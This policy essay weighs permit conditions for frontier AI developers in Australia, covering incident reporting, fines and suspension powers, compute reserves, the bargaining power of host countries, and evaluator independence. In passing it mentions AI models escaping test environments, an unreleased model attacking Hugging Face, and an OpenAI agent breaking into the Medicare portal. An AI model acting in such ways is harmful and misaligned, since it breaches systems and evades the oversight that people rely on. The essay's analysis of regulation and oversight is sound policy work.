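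Embedding evaluators in companies could not make safety tests more reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Embedded evaluators are therefore better at finding out whether a company followed its procedures than whether its model is safe. To enforce a reporting duty, the authority mostly needs to know whether the company followed its procedures.

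Employees may know about an incident before any evaluator does. Soon after the September pledges, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators will learn much less if staff think talking to them is dangerous. A permit should protect employees who give information to an approved evaluator or the authority, and require the company to prove that any later dismissal had another cause.

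### Fines and suspension

Fines can deal with most breaches. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would tie civil penalties to global annual revenue and increase them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). For a late report, the authority might start with a published warning and a daily fine, then move to a percentage of revenue if the company reported late again. For undelivered computing time, the most useful penalty is more computing time, or its market price in cash.

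Suspending a training run is far more severe. If a run uses 100,000 chips that would rent for US$2 an hour, a 30-day suspension costs US$144 million, and more if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. A minister is unlikely to order that because a report was two days late, and a court might overturn the order. The company knows this, so the threat gives it little reason to file the next report on time. If the order closed the whole site, hospitals and universities would also lose their reserved machines, which gives the government another reason not to issue it.

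A smaller suspension is more credible. An authority could pause one run while inference and public jobs continued, or delay approval of the developer's next model. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can resume a paused run from the latest copy and use the chips for other work in the meantime.

The law should also keep punishment separate from protection. If a model keeps escaping its test environment, the regulator should be able to pause its training even if the company has reported every escape on time. If a company hides a harmless incident, the regulator should fine the company without pausing its training.

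### Powers to stop a model

British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons business committee wants a new regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled.

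Developers told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different safety thresholds and judge their own models against them. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

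This is a strong argument for a power to stop the release of downloadable models, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. It also applies to some models still in development, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. But as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond Britain's legal reach. The power to pause training would therefore rarely apply in Britain, whereas the power to suspend a service would work wherever the company had trained the model.

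Anthropic's draft bill for the United States would let a federal judge decide, at the Commerce Department's request, whether to halt a model. Every other federal agency would lose any power to halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

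The export controls of June 2026 show why a company would want a court involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, and that the company shut them off for every customer to be sure of complying. Customers had no access from 12 June until 1 July. A court would at least have made the government explain its reasons for the order.

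However, the draft sets a very high bar. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The test is foreseeable risk, not past harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could qualify if it showed that the model was about to do something much worse. Proving that to a judge would take time, and the court's power, as reported, covers a model's release or use but may not extend to its training. A permit law could combine speed with review by letting the regulator pause a training run for seven days on its own authority and requiring a court order for a longer pause.

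### Whether a company would accept the terms

A company will accept a permit if

L + P + M − C > N,

where L is the yearly value of legal certainty, P the value of the electricity on offer, M the value of any market access that depends on the permit, C the cost of the conditions, and N what the next-best country offers. Each country's figures are net of the ordinary costs of building and running a site there.

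The market access that comes with a permit is often worth close to nothing, because a company that trains in Texas can still sell to Australians. It would be worth a lot only if the government reserved something for permit holders, such as public contracts. Australia therefore has to attract companies mostly with legal certainty and electricity.

Suppose Anthropic spent the reported US$15 billion evenly over five years, or US$3 billion a year. At the full 1.4 gigawatts, the example reserve of 1 per cent would be worth US$175 million a year if every chip-hour were used and valued at US$2. A research duty of 1 per cent of site spending would add US$30 million, and reporting and audits perhaps US$10 million. C would then be US$215 million a year, about 7 per cent of the annual investment. If a site in Canada were worth US$1 billion a year to the company, a site in Australia would have to be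 worth more than US$1.215 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of the conditions, to be the better choice. The burden is probably lower than 7 per cent, because the investment figure seems to leave out much of the cost of the chips.

Measuring the reserve in days of delay avoids guessing the price of a chip-hour. Over a five-year permit, a 1 per cent reserve uses as much computing as the company would lose if the whole site opened 18 days late. The table assumes that the site opens at full size and that the chips would sit idle during a delay.

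| Reserve | Annual market value, every hour used | Equivalent delay to the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | US$175 million | 18 days |
| 5% | US$876 million | 3 months |
| 10% | US$1.75 billion | 6 months |

Delays in this industry are much longer than 18 days. The United States Studies Centre reports that American companies choose sites mainly by how soon they can get reliable electricity, and that a grid connection in Virginia takes four to seven years. If Australia could connect a site a year sooner than its rivals, the company would still come out ahead even with a 10 per cent reserve. By the same arithmetic, an approval process that wasted three weeks would set the company back more than a 1 per cent reserve would. PM&C promises in its consultation paper that the new standards will speed up approvals, and faster approvals may do more to attract companies than any easing of the conditions.

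### Would companies leave?

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly threatened to stay away over copyright. This is evidence that L matters a great deal to them, but we can infer little from it about how much C they would tolerate. The threats are also a negotiating position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, describes AI companies offering billions in data centre investment to get a copyright exemption, and a Labor government split over the offer.

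The companies have alternatives to Australia. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, writing in The Strategist, names Canada, Japan and the United States, where early rulings have favoured developers. He wants the government to adopt his permit quickly, so he has a reason to emphasise the competition. The United States Studies Centre considers Canada the country most comparable to Australia, because it has land and hydroelectric power and belongs to the same intelligence alliance. American cloud companies have disclosed investments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia, so Australia is one of several large markets.

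Regulation affects where companies release models. Research by GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States, Elle Smith reports. But postponing a release costs a company little, and moving a data centre is a much bigger decision. Even with the AI Act, about nine in ten releases reached the EU without such a delay.

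There is some evidence that companies would accept terms. Anthropic has said it is open to conditions that support creators. Microsoft was the first large cloud company to formally align with Australia's March expectations, but this is weak evidence because the expectations specify no amounts. Western Australia's gas exporters kept investing under a firm 15 per cent reserve, but they could not move the gas field, whereas AI companies can train their models elsewhere.

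Albanese was more confident in July, when he said Australia "can set the terms" because of its land, energy, researchers and stable institutions, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. Belinda Dennett, who runs the industry body Data Centres Australia, replied that the detail would determine whether the new laws attracted or deterred investment.

She is right, though a reserve of about 1 per cent and a modest research duty are probably too small to decide where a company trains. Nobody has yet tested this by offering a frontier developer a permit with conditions like these. Copyright and the wait for electricity matter more. Companies might stay away even if copyright were settled. In 2025 the Productivity Commission was unsure whether a copyright exception would bring the training of large models to Australia, according to Allens' *Harnessing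 AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). Anthropic's proposal has since made that more likely, at least for one company.

### How bargaining power changes after construction

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between foreign investors and host governments. Before a company digs a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is profitable, the company cannot move it, and the government can demand more. Newfoundland's regulator did much the same when it increased the research obligations of oil companies that had already built their platforms.

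The United States Studies Centre expects a similar effect from data centres. It argues that a company with scarce and expensive hardware in Australia cannot easily withdraw it, and that early commitments will shape the industry for decades. This is true of the buildings, substations and power lines, but chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

Suppose a company installs US$10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. In the first year, the government could demand another US$100 million annually and expect the company to pay rather than abandon the chips. After four years, the chips are worth only US$2 billion and the company is deciding where to put their replacements, so the same demand could lead it to invest the next US$10 billion in another country. If the company instead replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it can reduce its presence gradually by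 installing the new ones in Texas.

Workloads can move faster still. A developer can copy a partly trained model to another country in hours. If it has chips available there, it can finish the training and use the Australian site only for inference. Any duty that applied only while the company trained in Australia would then end, even though its machines were still there.

The government therefore has the most power just after a large delivery of chips, and less as the chips age. It should set the main terms before construction and not raise them during a permit, since the company would take an increase into account at the next upgrade. Grid capacity gives the government more lasting influence, because a connection is scarce, lasts for decades and cannot be used anywhere else. If the compute reserve is a condition of the connection, it will still apply when the tenant changes. The duty would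 then fall on the data centre's operator, who would have to pass it on through the lease.

### Permits compared with other instruments

A government could pursue the same aims with a general law that covers every developer serving the country, a levy on AI revenue, public spending or negotiated contracts. The table compares these options for each duty.

| Instrument | Incident reporting | Computing for public-interest work | Domestic research |
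|---|---|---|---|
| Permit condition | Covers training in the country, including unreleased models | Can secure new chips and spare capacity, but only from companies that train locally | Can secure money and early access, but charges only companies that train locally |
| General law | Covers foreign developers that serve the country | Hard to apply to companies with no local machines | Can require access to models for testing |
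| Levy | Can pay for investigators | Can rent or buy any hardware, at market prices | Provides money wherever the company trains |
| Public spending | Can pay for investigators | Gives the public the most control; taxpayers carry the risk | Independent of companies, but exposed to budget cuts |
| Contract | Covers only companies that agree | Can specify hours, chips and dates | Suits joint projects and the teaching of skills |

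Incident reporting works better as a general duty than as a permit condition. No company was training a frontier model in Australia when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, so a permit condition on local training would not have applied. A law covering every frontier developer that serves Australians would have applied to the incident.

Enforcing a general duty against a foreign company is harder but feasible. The government can fine the company's local subsidiary, exclude the company from public contracts or, for a serious breach, suspend its service. Britain's proposed clause would apply to foreign developers through their customers. Smith explains that the developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre could be covered by the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a critical supplier.

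Two kinds of developer could still escape the rules. The first publishes model weights for anyone to download and has no office or customers in the country. The Commons committee expects Chinese models of this kind to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to adopt. The companies that run these models for Australian or British customers would have to report incidents, though they would know less about the causes than the developer.

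The other kind falls below a compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that California's law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A general reporting law should therefore also cover models with very many users or dangerous capabilities, even if they were trained with little compute.

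The strongest objection to a general duty is that developers might keep their best models out of a small country to avoid it. That is plausible if the duty is a licence that delays every release, but much less plausible if it is a short notice after a serious incident, since companies would be sending one to California or Brussels anyway.

A permit can still give inspectors access to a company's local training site and its logs, and it covers a developer that trains in the country but sells nothing there. The permit should refer to the general law's definition of an incident, so that companies do not have to follow two definitions.

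A levy would be a better way to fund research than a permit condition. A research duty in a permit charges companies that train models in Australia but exempts those that train them in Texas and sell to the same customers, which discourages local training. A levy on revenue from Australian customers would treat both alike, so it would give no company a reason to move training abroad. Companies could avoid the levy by shifting revenue between subsidiaries, so the law would have to base it on where the customers are.

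Early access to models also belongs in general law, because officials need to test any powerful model that Australians will use. Joint projects and the teaching of engineering skills are better left to contracts, because an unwilling teacher can satisfy a legal duty without passing on anything useful. Contracts also carry less risk under treaties that restrict demands for technology transfer.

The compute reserve has a stronger case for a permit, because only a company with machines in the country can provide it. But a contract signed in return for grid capacity or a faster approval could secure the same computing hours. Contracts are quicker to adjust to each site, but permit conditions are easier for the public to check and treat every company alike. A government negotiating deal by deal may favour whoever has the best access to ministers. A standard contract with published terms would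 have most of the benefits of both.

### Protecting large companies from competition

Critics of licensing worry that permits would protect the companies that already lead the industry. Compliance has fixed costs. A reporting and audit team that costs US$10 million a year would be a negligible expense for Anthropic, but in one year it would use half the funds of a start-up that had raised US$20 million. Large companies also help to write the rules, as Anthropic has tried to do with its draft bill.

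A high threshold for safety conditions would address much of this concern. Under a threshold like the one in Anthropic's framework, a challenger would have years to grow before the duties applied, so the rule would, if anything, slightly favour newcomers. But it could miss a dangerous model that a small company trained cheaply, so the authority would need the power to apply the conditions to a specific model by name.

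A bargain permit should instead be open to all, with a fee that rises with size, because small companies are better off with one. According to Allens, the Productivity Commission thought a copyright exception could make a difference to smaller models that Australian research institutions and medical technology firms might train.

Scarce electricity could also entrench companies. A developer that secured a 1.4-gigawatt connection and left most of it unused for years would keep rivals off the grid. The government can prevent this by cancelling any part of a connection that the developer has not started using by an agreed date.

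Unclear rules probably harm small companies more than strict rules do. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, criticised the informal American system in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company must do to get a powerful model approved, so officials would keep refusing until they had a standard. Ball was writing in a personal capacity just after his employer had to limit a release, but he also thought the government was right to worry about catastrophic risks. A large company can survive months of waiting while its lobbyists find out what officials want, so a permit with published tests and a deadline for decisions would help smaller companies most.

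### A regulator that depends on the companies

Frontier companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Governments have also wasted the expertise they had. Ball says the Trump administration hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, then fired him within days.

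There are so few specialists that the same people advise governments and work for the companies. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Ball, has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that the study is biased, but a regulator's staff will find it awkward to fine a company where they hope to work next. Paying officials more and making them wait before joining a permit holder would both help, though a long wait would discourage some good candidates from joining the regulator.

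Outside evaluators have a more direct conflict, because the companies they assess usually hire them. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September California adopted laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their auditors as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That is a weak safeguard, because an auditor who reports problems may not be hired again. It would be better for the authority to choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all frontier developers that serve the country. Parliament should set the authority's budget, since a regulator funded by permit fees would have a reason to issue more permits.

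The same problem arises with the computing that investigators need. The Next Web (2026) points out that in the largest outside investigation so far, OpenAI was the subject, paid for the computing and supplied the AI tool that did the analysis. The EU has gone some way towards independence with a scientific panel of 60 experts, who can trigger the European Commission's powers to investigate by issuing an alert about a dangerous model, but the panel still has no settled source of computing for its own tests. An authority that used a permit holder's compute reserve to test that company's models would depend on the company for both the evidence and the means of examining it, so safety testing should have first claim on publicly owned machines.
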